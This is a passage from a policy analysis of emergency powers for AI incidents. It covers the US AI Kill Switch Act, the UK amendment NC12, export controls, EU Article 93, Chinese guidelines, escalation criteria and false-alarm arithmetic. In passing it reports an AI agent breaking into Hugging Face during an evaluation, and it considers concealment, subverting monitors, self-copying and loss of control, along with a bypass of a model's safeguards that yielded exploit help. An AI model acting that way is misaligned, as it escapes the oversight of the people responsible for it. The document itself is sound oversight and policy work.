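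Besides the exclusion for testing, another obstacle is the bill's requirement that the goal be unintended. OpenAI plainly did not intend a break-in at Hugging Face, but it did intend the model to break into something. It said that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and Thierer describes a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". The government might have a stronger case under the items on concealment or on subverting a monitoring mechanism, if the agent's logs supported them, but those items also apply only outside testing.

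The bill also applies only to a company that offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the text would exempt an unreleased model, which has no revenue, and a model released in March would stay exempt until the following January, although a court might treat a company's whole product line as one technology. The Secretary could fix these conditions by rule, because the bill requires regular updates to the definitions of the companies and systems it covers. The Secretary has no such power over the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could change the testing exclusion.

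The copy of the bill on Representative Ted Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The date suggests that the bill was not a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, a concern reported by Reason, and it may explain why the wording fits the breach so badly. The sponsors also cited two Anthropic models whose cyber capabilities led the Department of Commerce to restrict access through export controls, but the wording fits that example no better, because a capability alone is not a covered incident.

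Excluding tests makes sense because safety researchers deliberately try to provoke sabotage and concealment, and companies would have an incentive to test less if each successful attempt counted as an incident. But the exclusion should apply only to what a system does inside the test environment. Congress could still count any effect on a computer whose owner had not agreed to take part as an incident.

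### The British amendment and China's severity levels

The British text, amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, comes from the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The House of Commons had not considered it by 3 June 2026. As set out in Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an "AI security or operational emergency" exists when the Secretary of State has "reasonable grounds to believe" three things together:

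- there is a security or operational compromise of one or more relevant network and information systems
- the use or operation of an AI system in a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

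NC12 lets the British Secretary act on a belief about what a compromise could lead to, while the American Secretary must find that an incident has occurred. That makes NC12 much better suited to an attack in progress. It also avoids the question of intent, since it covers AI that acts "through autonomous or non-autonomous means". Under the American bill, officials may have to establish what a developer or operator intended before they know whether they can act. But NC12's test is vague. A minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe in a reasonable likelihood, and a company would find it hard to prove that either was missing.

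NC12 defines an emergency more narrowly than the American bill. A chatbot that helps someone design a pathogen would not qualify, because it compromises no network. Stealing model weights is a compromise, but it would not meet the second condition if the thief did not use AI. The amendment also applies only to AI available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. It would therefore not cover a model that its developer uses only for its own research, and the American bill might not either.

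China's cybersecurity standards body, TC260, has issued guidelines for security incidents at generative AI services, as MLex reports in *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents*. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and define four levels of severity. Unlike a single threshold, graded levels let officials begin a modest response early and raise the level as they learn more, without first having to decide whether the incident is an emergency.

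How early an incident's grade rises depends on what the grade measures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes an AI catastrophe as one causing dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and compares this with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. If officials waited for losses on that scale before raising an AI incident to the highest level, the grade would mostly reflect harm that had already happened. An AI grading scale needs to count expected harm as well, or let certain behaviour raise the level by itself.

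### Criteria for international escalation

In 2026, Gomez, Caio Machado and their colleagues proposed eight criteria for a later decision, whether an incident needs the involvement of other governments. An official works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results: escalate (the incident needs international coordination), alert (share information or offer help) or discard.

| Criterion | Question | Result if yes | Data needed |
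|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI in the causal chain? | Continue | The developer's interaction logs |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude the field, such as military use? | Discard | Who was using the system, and for what |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Has AI given expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, have a dangerous model's weights escaped, or has the developer lost control? | Escalate | Chat and security logs; proof that the developer can still stop the system |
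| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? | Assess them together | Reports from all companies, in common categories |
| 5. Harm | Does harm of a recognised type reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Evidence from victims, hospitals, courts and regulators |
| 6. Spread | Has harm reached two countries, or does containing it require action abroad? | Escalate | Number of dependent systems; countries affected |
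| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible damage in one country affect others? | Escalate | What the country can restore; who depends on it |
| 8. Near miss | Could a narrowly averted, severe failure recur in other companies' systems or other countries? | Alert | Near-miss reports, which no binding AI rules require separately |

The third criterion is the most worth borrowing for a national plan. It covers stolen weights whenever nobody has confirmed containment, so the theft in California would qualify on the Monday morning. Its wording on loss of control is also better than the Kill Switch Act's. Officials ask whether the developer lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" the system, which they can check by having the developer try, without working out what goal the system was pursuing. Uncertainty counts against the developer, which is right when only the developer can resolve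 it.

Gomez and colleagues measure permanent harm with a number, D, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). They estimate it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control, restoring the technology and restoring society. The first estimate may take hours and the last may take years, so at the first report officials use the highest value of D consistent with the evidence and lower it as they learn more. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where wrongly treating a permanent harm as reversible may mean permanently losing options.

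Of the team's ten test incidents, five ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard. The severity scale did poorly because it measures tangible losses and does not add up harms of different kinds, so neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm to chatbot users reached level 4 in any one category. According to the team's fuller account, both cases escalated only because the harm crossed borders. One discarded case was a school shooting in Canada, where OpenAI had allegedly flagged the attacker's violent conversations but not told the authorities. The case failed the first criterion because the AI had not caused the attack, even though a warning might have helped the police.

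Missing data is a larger problem than the questions themselves. The team lacked information in nearly every test, most often logs and internal safety assessments that only developers hold and are unlikely to share without a legal duty. Intelligence services and journalists uncovered the Russian influence campaigns among the ten cases, and even complete access to developers' logs would not have revealed them. Without the power to demand records from developers and a working contact in the intelligence services, an office that applies these criteria will leave many of the questions unanswered.

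### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a government receives 200 reports a year, two of which describe real emergencies, and its trigger fires on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the rest. On average, it would fire 1.8 times a year for real emergencies (90% of 2) and 9.9 times for false ones (5% of 198). Only about 15% of the roughly 12 activations would be real. When real emergencies are rare, even a small error rate can make most activations false alarms.

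Whether 15% is good enough depends on what an activation does. Ten false alarms a year would soon discredit the arrangement if each one shut down a service that hospitals rely on, but they would be a trivial burden if each one only put six people on a call for an hour. This is an argument for having two stages, with a loose trigger that makes officials convene and verify the incident, followed by a strict one for an order or a declaration.

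In this example, the loose trigger catches 99% of real emergencies and fires on 20% of other reports. Officials then review each case, confirming 95% of the real emergencies that reach them and 5% of the false alarms. To compare outcomes, the example counts a meeting as a loss of 1 unit, a false order as 100 and a missed emergency as 10,000.

| Per year | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings to verify | 0 | 41.6 |
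| Orders in real emergencies | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| False orders | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Share of orders that are justified | 15% | 49% |
| Emergencies missed | 1 in 5 years | 1 in about 8 years |
| Total cost in units | 2,990 | about 1,430 |

Two stages catch slightly more emergencies than a single trigger and produce a fifth as many false orders, but they require a meeting most weeks. With a single trigger, a designer can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more emergencies. With two stages, the designer can make the first one oversensitive, because a false alarm there leads only to a meeting.

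The result assumes that the checks make independent mistakes and that verification takes no time. If the officials at the meeting merely reread the developer's report, whatever misled the first stage will mislead them too, so they need different evidence, such as a test by outside experts or a direct look at the logs. If verification causes a delay, two stages still give a lower expected loss on these numbers as long as the delay adds less than about 830 units to the loss from each real emergency, or roughly 8% of the loss from missing one. An hour's delay would probably stay under that limit for a stolen model, but it might not for a system that was copying itself onto new machines every few minutes.

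### Automatic or discretionary triggers

For the fastest cases, Gomez and colleagues, like Gruetzemacher, use the stock market's automatic trading halts as a model. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms reacting to one another briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in share value within 15 minutes.

A trading halt can be automatic because everyone can see the price, and because the halt is short and does little damage if it proves unnecessary. Few AI incidents have a measure as clear as a share price. The nearest equivalents are simple facts about control, such as a system that keeps running after a shutdown command or a large unexplained transfer of weights out of a data centre. Facts like these could trigger a temporary hold without waiting for an official's decision. A full shutdown should not be automatic, because an attacker who knew the trigger could set it off on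 purpose to take down a service on which a country depended.

Discretion suits the second stage, where officials must weigh a danger against the damage that an order would do. Under both the American bill and the British amendment, the Secretary "may" issue an order once the condition exists. Neither requires anyone to convene when a warning arrives, so both lack the first stage. Both require a report to the legislature after an order, but not an explanation when the official decides against one. An official who hesitated through a real emergency would therefore leave no record of having considered it. A better clause would require a named official to record the reasons if they had issued no order by a set time.

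## Declaring an emergency: who decides and with what powers

Officials can ask a company to stop a model, but they need legal powers if the company refuses, as its leaders do in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario. In December 2026 the American President and British ministers could declare an emergency, but only under general laws written for wars, disasters and shortages. The European Commission can restrict an AI model but cannot declare an emergency. Powers designed for an AI emergency exist only in bills and amendments.

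| Who decides | Law | What it allows | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US President | National Emergencies Act and the statutes it unlocks | Mainly sanctions on foreigners and control of communications | In force |
| US Department of Commerce | Export controls | Barring foreign nationals from a technology | In force; used on two AI models in June 2026 |
| US Secretary of Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | Ordering a company to limit or shut down a model | Bill |
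| The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Temporary regulations on almost any subject | In force |
| UK Secretary of State | Amendment NC12 | Shutting down data centres and the AI systems in them | Proposal |
| European Commission | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model | In force |

### American powers already in force

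In the United States, the President would declare the emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires only a proclamation. It does not define an emergency or require Congress to vote beforehand. The declaration only activates powers in other statutes, and the President has to specify which ones. It lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but needs two-thirds of both chambers if the President vetoes.

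These powers work better against a foreign thief than against an American company that has lost control of its model. If someone abroad stole a model's weights, the President could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which permits sanctions in response to a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country. The Treasury could freeze the thief's assets and forbid American cloud companies to supply the thief with computing power. But if an American company lost control of a model in its data centre, the threat would usually have no foreign source, so the act would not apply.

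The President could also try to cut the model off from its networks. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations in a national emergency, and "wire" facilities as well in a war or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers the internet. Even if it does, closing a line would disconnect everyone who shared it.

The President can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without declaring an emergency, though Congress has to renew the act's main powers every few years. It lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers report their largest training runs, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A government lawyer might argue that the power to allocate computing includes the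 power to take it away from a dangerous model. A court could well disagree, since Congress wrote the act to get things made.

Federal investigators with evidence of a crime can also ask a judge for a warrant to seize servers, but a model can become dangerous without anyone committing a crime. California's governor can proclaim a state of emergency over "extreme peril" to people or property, and state law gives cyberterrorism as an example. The governor may then commandeer private property, which the state must pay for. That power could cover a data centre in California, but the governor has no authority over a copy of the model running in Texas.

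### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the federal government used export controls, a power not designed for AI, to interrupt access to two frontier models. The Department of Commerce placed the controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model would then identify software weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them.

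The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored the models less than a month after suspending them.

Roll Call does not name the regulation that Commerce used. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules that implement it treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and they let Commerce impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. That would explain why the restriction depended on nationality, even though an American could have used the same bypass to attack the same software.

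*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, complains that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". The complaint about the law is fair, although Commerce had not ordered the general shutdown, which was Anthropic's way of complying. Export law controls who may receive a technology, so it is a poor basis for telling a company to stop running a model for its own American staff or to preserve its logs. A company could also argue that a customer who types questions into a hosted service receives no controlled technology.

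Export law, though, lets officials act quickly, because they need no declaration and no proof that anyone has suffered harm. Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review of agency action, so a company is unlikely to get one reversed quickly. This matters to the objection that officials might abuse a dedicated shutdown power, because export law already gives them a power with fewer safeguards.

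### An order under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence. The text from the U.S. Congress sets out this procedure:

1. The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement.
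2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. This may mean suspending particular accounts, ending users' access, stopping the model from producing output, or shutting it down.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), tells operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
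4. CISA checks this through an audit, an inspection or a review of the technical evidence.
5. The Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order. The bill sets no deadline for the report.
6. The company has 48 hours from the order to petition the Secretary for reconsideration. The order stays in force meanwhile.
7. The Secretary has five days to decide on the petition. If the Secretary does not answer, the petition fails.
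8. The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order. It has 60 days from the order to do so.

Suppose the bill were law and an order reached a company at 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026. The company would have until 09:00 on Wednesday to petition the Secretary. If it used all of that time, the Secretary could wait until the following Monday to reply, and the model might stay offline for a week before anyone reconsidered the decision. The bill does not require the company to petition first, so it could go to court on the afternoon of 7 December and ask the judges to suspend the order. It would have until Friday 5 February 2027 to file.

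A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules, such as the duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism. For the smallest company the bill covers, with $500 million a year from the technology, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. A company that earns $36.5 billion a year from it would lose $100 million a day if obeying the order meant giving up all that revenue, which is five times the maximum penalty. The lost revenue and the maximum penalty are equal at about $7.3 billion a year. CISA must also give the company notice and the chance of a hearing before imposing a penalty. For a large company, the more serious threat is therefore that the Attorney General can ask a district court to enforce the order, because executives who then defied the court would risk being held in contempt.

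The bill excuses a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period seems sensible for faults that engineers find during routine checks, but it applies to the whole section, so a company whose off switch failed when an emergency order arrived could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the grace period.

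An order also has no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for when the Secretary must lift it. The bill provides no compensation if the Secretary was wrong. After the first week, the company depends on the court or the Secretary's discretion to get its product back.

### Which companies the order could reach

The government could reasonably argue that the shutdown provisions cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, if the company already sells another large model. The bill's conditions on revenue and third-party access seem to exempt the research model, but the model on sale would make the company a covered entity, and the shutdown provisions refer to "a covered technology of such covered entity". A covered technology is any AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it.

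This argument would not help with a new company that had raised billions and built a powerful model but sold nothing, because no reading of the text would cover a company with no customers or revenue. The Secretary could still add it by rule, and the bill directs the Secretary to consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. The first such rule is due within 90 days of enactment. It would be safer for Congress to drop the revenue and third-party conditions for any model above the computing threshold.

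Whether a model meets that threshold can change with cloud prices, because the bill measures computing power at the "prevailing market price". If prices fell by a quarter, computing that costs $120 million today would cost $90 million. The company could then argue that the law no longer covered its model, even though the model was just as dangerous. A threshold based on a fixed number of computing operations, like the one in SB 53, avoids this problem.

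The bill appears to cover a cloud provider that runs another firm's model for customers and earns enough from it, so the Secretary could send orders to both the provider and the developer. A landlord that only supplies a building and electricity does not operate the model, so the Secretary could not order it to cut the power. The bill would also do little about published model weights, since the publisher may earn nothing from them and can't switch off other people's copies.

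Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July. In September TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* described it as in the very early stages. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. They might also have to settle who holds the power, because the FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, two secretaries could give the same company different orders about the same model.

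### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

British ministers already have a much broader power than any American official. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the King, on ministers' advice, can make emergency regulations. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King's formal approval would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning or destroying property, so they could easily include an order to switch off a data centre.

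The act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or terrorism that seriously threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The event may take place abroad, and it may be "about to occur", so ministers could act before an AI-run attack brought down the electricity grid. Their case for acting would be weaker if tests suggested only that a model might escape from a laboratory within a few months.

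Ministers must also believe that the need is urgent and that existing law is too slow or too weak, and the regulations must be proportionate. Parliament receives the regulations as soon as practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor NC12 has an automatic end like this.

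The act would be hard to use in practice because officials would have to draft the regulations during the crisis, for data centres that had never installed a way to isolate a single model or practised doing it. The regulations cannot create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. Officials would also have little experience to draw on, because ministers relied on public health law instead during the Covid pandemic.

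In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that the government lacked powers to intervene in an AI crisis. It proposed giving ministers powers in advance, including powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to a model in an emergency. The power to demand information may be the more valuable of the two, because ministers who can't see a developer's logs will struggle to show that the conditions of the 2004 act are met.

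### Amendment NC12

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have dealt with the practical weakness, but only once ministers had made regulations under it. Those regulations would let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems it runs, in what the amendment calls an AI security or operational emergency. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply with a direction, maintain a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not reopen until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

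The direct power covers only shutdown. A minister who wanted to slow a system or suspend a few accounts would need a different power, which makes it harder to act early on uncertain evidence. The Kill Switch Act is better on this point because the Secretary can choose the mildest measure that works.

The minister must report the reasons for a direction to Parliament within seven days of giving it, and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. This is a better safeguard than the American bill's report to Congress, which could arrive months later. But the amendment does not provide for a vote, so members could criticise a shutdown without being able to end it.

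NC12 also allows applications to the High Court, which could cancel or change the measures and award compensation. The right to apply arises when the minister uses enforcement powers, such as closing premises or turning off systems, because of a suspected offence, but it does not expressly arise when an operator obeys a shutdown direction. A company that cooperated could still seek ordinary judicial review, but it is surely wrong that the clause gives an express route to compensation only to a company that resisted.

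The amendment requires written notice, as soon as reasonably practicable, of action that the minister has already taken. Computer Weekly overstates this requirement when it describes the government as having to give operators as much notice as possible of a planned shutdown. Notifying operators afterwards is defensible in an emergency, since advance notice could delay action by hours.

ControlAI, the campaign group behind the proposal, stresses in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the proposal could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The term appears only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, and it does not affect when a minister may order a shutdown.

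### The Lords amendment and the government's answer

The Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 evidently was not added to it, since the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September. He argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that his amendment also covered data centres.

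The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes its spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. Officials said they were considering further targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

The spokesperson was right that Britain cannot stop an American company from training a model in America, so a British shutdown power would not be enough on its own. But if attackers were running a model in a data centre near London, a minister could use the power to stop that copy. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI gave this as one of the main uses of NC12, and the government's answer did not address it.

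In October the government added its own AI clause to the bill, and critics disagree about how far it goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. In November Miller, in *Cyber security*, made the opposite complaint. He said the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Neither critic describes a power to order an emergency shutdown. On 1 December ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming".

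MPs have since called for broader powers. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in British law. The committee wants an AI bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the UK AI Security Institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment, and suspend services with uncontrollable risks. A power over training would cover the internal models that NC12 leaves out.

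10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that at the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee gives ministers an obvious place to discuss whether to declare an emergency, but they would still depend mainly on the 2004 act to order a shutdown against a company's wishes.

### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

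No EU official can gain new powers over an AI company by declaring an emergency. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Council, which represents national governments, can activate an emergency mode for the internal market under a 2024 regulation, but that law is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving.

The Commission has a direct power over frontier models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It has been able to use both powers since 2 August 2026.

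The ordinary procedure is slow. The Commission would ask for documents, evaluate the model if those were not enough, and perhaps open a formal dialogue with the provider before requesting any action. The provider then has the right to a hearing, with at least ten working days to make its case. If that period began on Monday 7 December 2026, the Commission would have to wait until 21 December.

The law allows a faster route. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation, but Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model. Companies normally have a right to be heard first, but in urgent cases the Commission can act and hear them afterwards. It could therefore act within days, or even hours, if it had its evidence and decision-makers ready. The law does not require it to prepare for this, and a written procedure for urgent cases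 would be an easy improvement.

Even a fast decision would have a limited effect. The Commission can use Article 93 to keep a model off the EU market, but not to stop it running, so a developer could withdraw its product from the EU and continue to use it in California. The Commission also addresses its request to the provider, so it could not use Article 93 to order a data centre to disconnect a stolen copy.

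### Broad early powers: for and against

The best argument for a dedicated power is that governments will act without one. In June, American officials who were worried about a model used existing law, which restricted the wrong group of people and led to a suspension for everybody. A law written for the purpose could have let them restrict one capability or a set of suspicious accounts, and required them to give reasons and allow a quick appeal. The Kill Switch Act would not have helped with its present trigger.

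Speed is the other main argument. Wasil and colleagues want development halted within 48 hours, and a minister who had to wait for lawyers to draft regulations could miss that deadline. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the American bill, says companies that can stop their systems will find it easier to sell them for high-stakes work. Ted Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, though people can support that without wanting a politician to control it.

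The most serious objection to these powers is that a government could abuse them. An administration could threaten to shut down a company's main product in order to win an unrelated dispute, and the company might give in before there was any order for a court to review. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary, the CISA director and both officials they consult serve the same President. Reports to the legislature and court review help, but they come after the order. Legislators could add an earlier check by requiring a written technical assessment from the government's testing body, which in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The Secretary could overrule the assessment, but Congress would receive it with the order.

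A shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the model. If a hospital uses it to sort urgent cases, patients could die after a sudden stop, even if the order was right. The Kill Switch Act, an American bill, requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules about companies' shutdown mechanisms. It doesn't require this for an actual order, which need only be proportionate to the incident. NC12 has no such requirement. The Kill Switch Act does mention one useful remedy, moving a dependent service to a backup or to an earlier version of the model. A better law would require the Secretary to ask who depends on the model before ordering a full shutdown, unless there was no time.

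Opponents in smaller markets also worry that developers will stay away. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures concern regulation in general, so they are weak evidence about an emergency power that a government might use once in ten years. A duty to submit every model for inspection would be much more likely to cause delays.

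Most of these objections are less serious if officials' powers expand only as evidence accumulates. An official on duty could order a hold of up to 72 hours on reasonable belief, limited to measures that the company can easily reverse. Only the Secretary could extend it, after a technical assessment and for no more than 30 days, the same limit as for British emergency regulations. A longer hold would need approval from a court or the legislature. A mistaken first order would then disrupt the company for at most three days, and anyone trying to punish the company by keeping its product offline beyond that would need other people's help.

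Compensation is harder to design. If the state had to repay all of a company's lost revenue, a mistaken week-long shutdown of a product earning $100 million a day would cost the state $700 million, and a minister might hesitate when immediate action was needed. If the state paid nothing, companies would have more reason to fight every order. Legislators could sensibly limit payment to cases where a court finds that the official had no reasonable grounds for the order, and make it available to companies that obeyed at once.

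## Leading the response: national plans, lead bodies and expertise

After a shutdown order stops a model, someone still has to find out what the model was doing, call in people who understand it, and tell hospitals and power companies what to expect. In June 2026 the American government had not decided who would do this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the restrictions on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle for influence among the Treasury Secretary, the President's chief of staff, his former AI adviser and several business leaders. CAISI, the government's testing body, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing, but neither had much effect on the decision.

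A government can avoid a scramble in an AI emergency by deciding in advance who will lead the response. It can add AI to an existing plan for disasters or cyberattacks, give its AI testing institute an emergency role, or create a new body.

| | Add AI to an existing plan | Give the testing institute an emergency role | Create a new body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The disaster or cyber agency | Ministers or the President's security staff, on the institute's advice | A unit or task force for AI |
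| Who is on call | Duty officers who know emergencies but seldom AI | AI testers, if someone pays for a rota | Whoever the founders hire or borrow |
| What it sees before a crisis | Reports that companies send | Models that companies submit for testing | What companies and other agencies pass on |
| Cost | Mainly staff time | American proposals run from $59 million to $155 million a year, plus up to $275 million to set up | Unknown for the US Super Intelligence Force |

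A government can also combine these designs. The most promising combination puts an existing emergency or cyber agency in charge of the response and gives the testing institute a legal right to advise that agency.

### AI in the general plan: China and Australia

China has added AI to the system it uses for other emergencies, which dates from the early 2000s and which officials call "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" is a set of emergency plans, from the national one down to local ones, and the three systems are the organisations, procedures and laws that support them. The national plan of February 2025 listed AI security as an area for mass monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

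Since September 2025 TC260's guide has applied the four phases of the Emergency Response Law to companies that offer generative AI. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes it, the guide asks a company to do the following:

1. Prevention and preparedness: invest in emergency arrangements before anything goes wrong.
2. Monitoring and early warning: watch continuously for trouble, preferably with automatic checks on what users type and what the model produces.
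3. Response and rescue: act swiftly once an emergency appears.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: assess how well the response worked.

Few of these provisions bind companies on catastrophic risks. The Emergency Response Law is binding, and so are the 2023 Interim Measures, which require companies to register public-facing models that could sway opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before release. An October 2025 update to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. But the TC260 guide is only guidance, as is the AI Safety Governance Framework, the national document that deals with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

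A Chinese developer must show that its public model upholds "core socialist values", but no equivalent rule requires it to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, made a voluntary pledge in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025.

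*Frontier Safety Policies* recommends making catastrophic-risk tests compulsory and requiring each developer to commit in advance to safeguards that apply once a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The paper compares these measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They would fill the largest gap in prevention, but officials would still need to know who takes charge once a model has escaped. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which wrote the Interim Measures, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, are the most likely to lead the response to an attack on networks. If a model had helped someone release a pathogen, health officials would have at least as strong a claim to lead.

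In a similar debate in Australia, the Open Forum article *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* calls for a plan specific to AI. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relies on the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, its general emergency policy. This is a reasonable start, because the framework already sets out how to choose a lead minister and a coordinating agency. But its critics are right that a general method is not enough if nobody has worked out in advance which specialists to call or what to ask the developer, which is usually in another country.

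General emergency agencies are best at dealing with consequences. They have duty officers around the clock, contacts in every region and practice in moving supplies, all of which they would need if an AI-run attack cut off a city's water. They are much less likely to notice the danger early. Wasil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the US National Preparedness Report did not mention AI-related risk, so American emergency managers had little reason to train for it.

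### AI in the cyber plan: the United States

The United States has a scheme for responding to major cyberattacks that could be extended to AI. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation, the cyber defence agency CISA helps the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. These roles would be clear if someone stole a developer's model weights. The scheme is poorly suited to a loss of control over an AI system, because the company that needs help also owns the system causing the trouble, and there may be no criminal to investigate.

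The AI Action Plan of July 2025 approached AI incidents through cybersecurity. It called for AI incident response to be built into "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices", as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, held a workshop in May 2026 that more than 400 people joined. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to update its main incident response guide. One part would cover cyber incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

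On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presents them as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation. The agencies recommend that companies hold drills, engage external auditors and build ways to stop an agent quickly, on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

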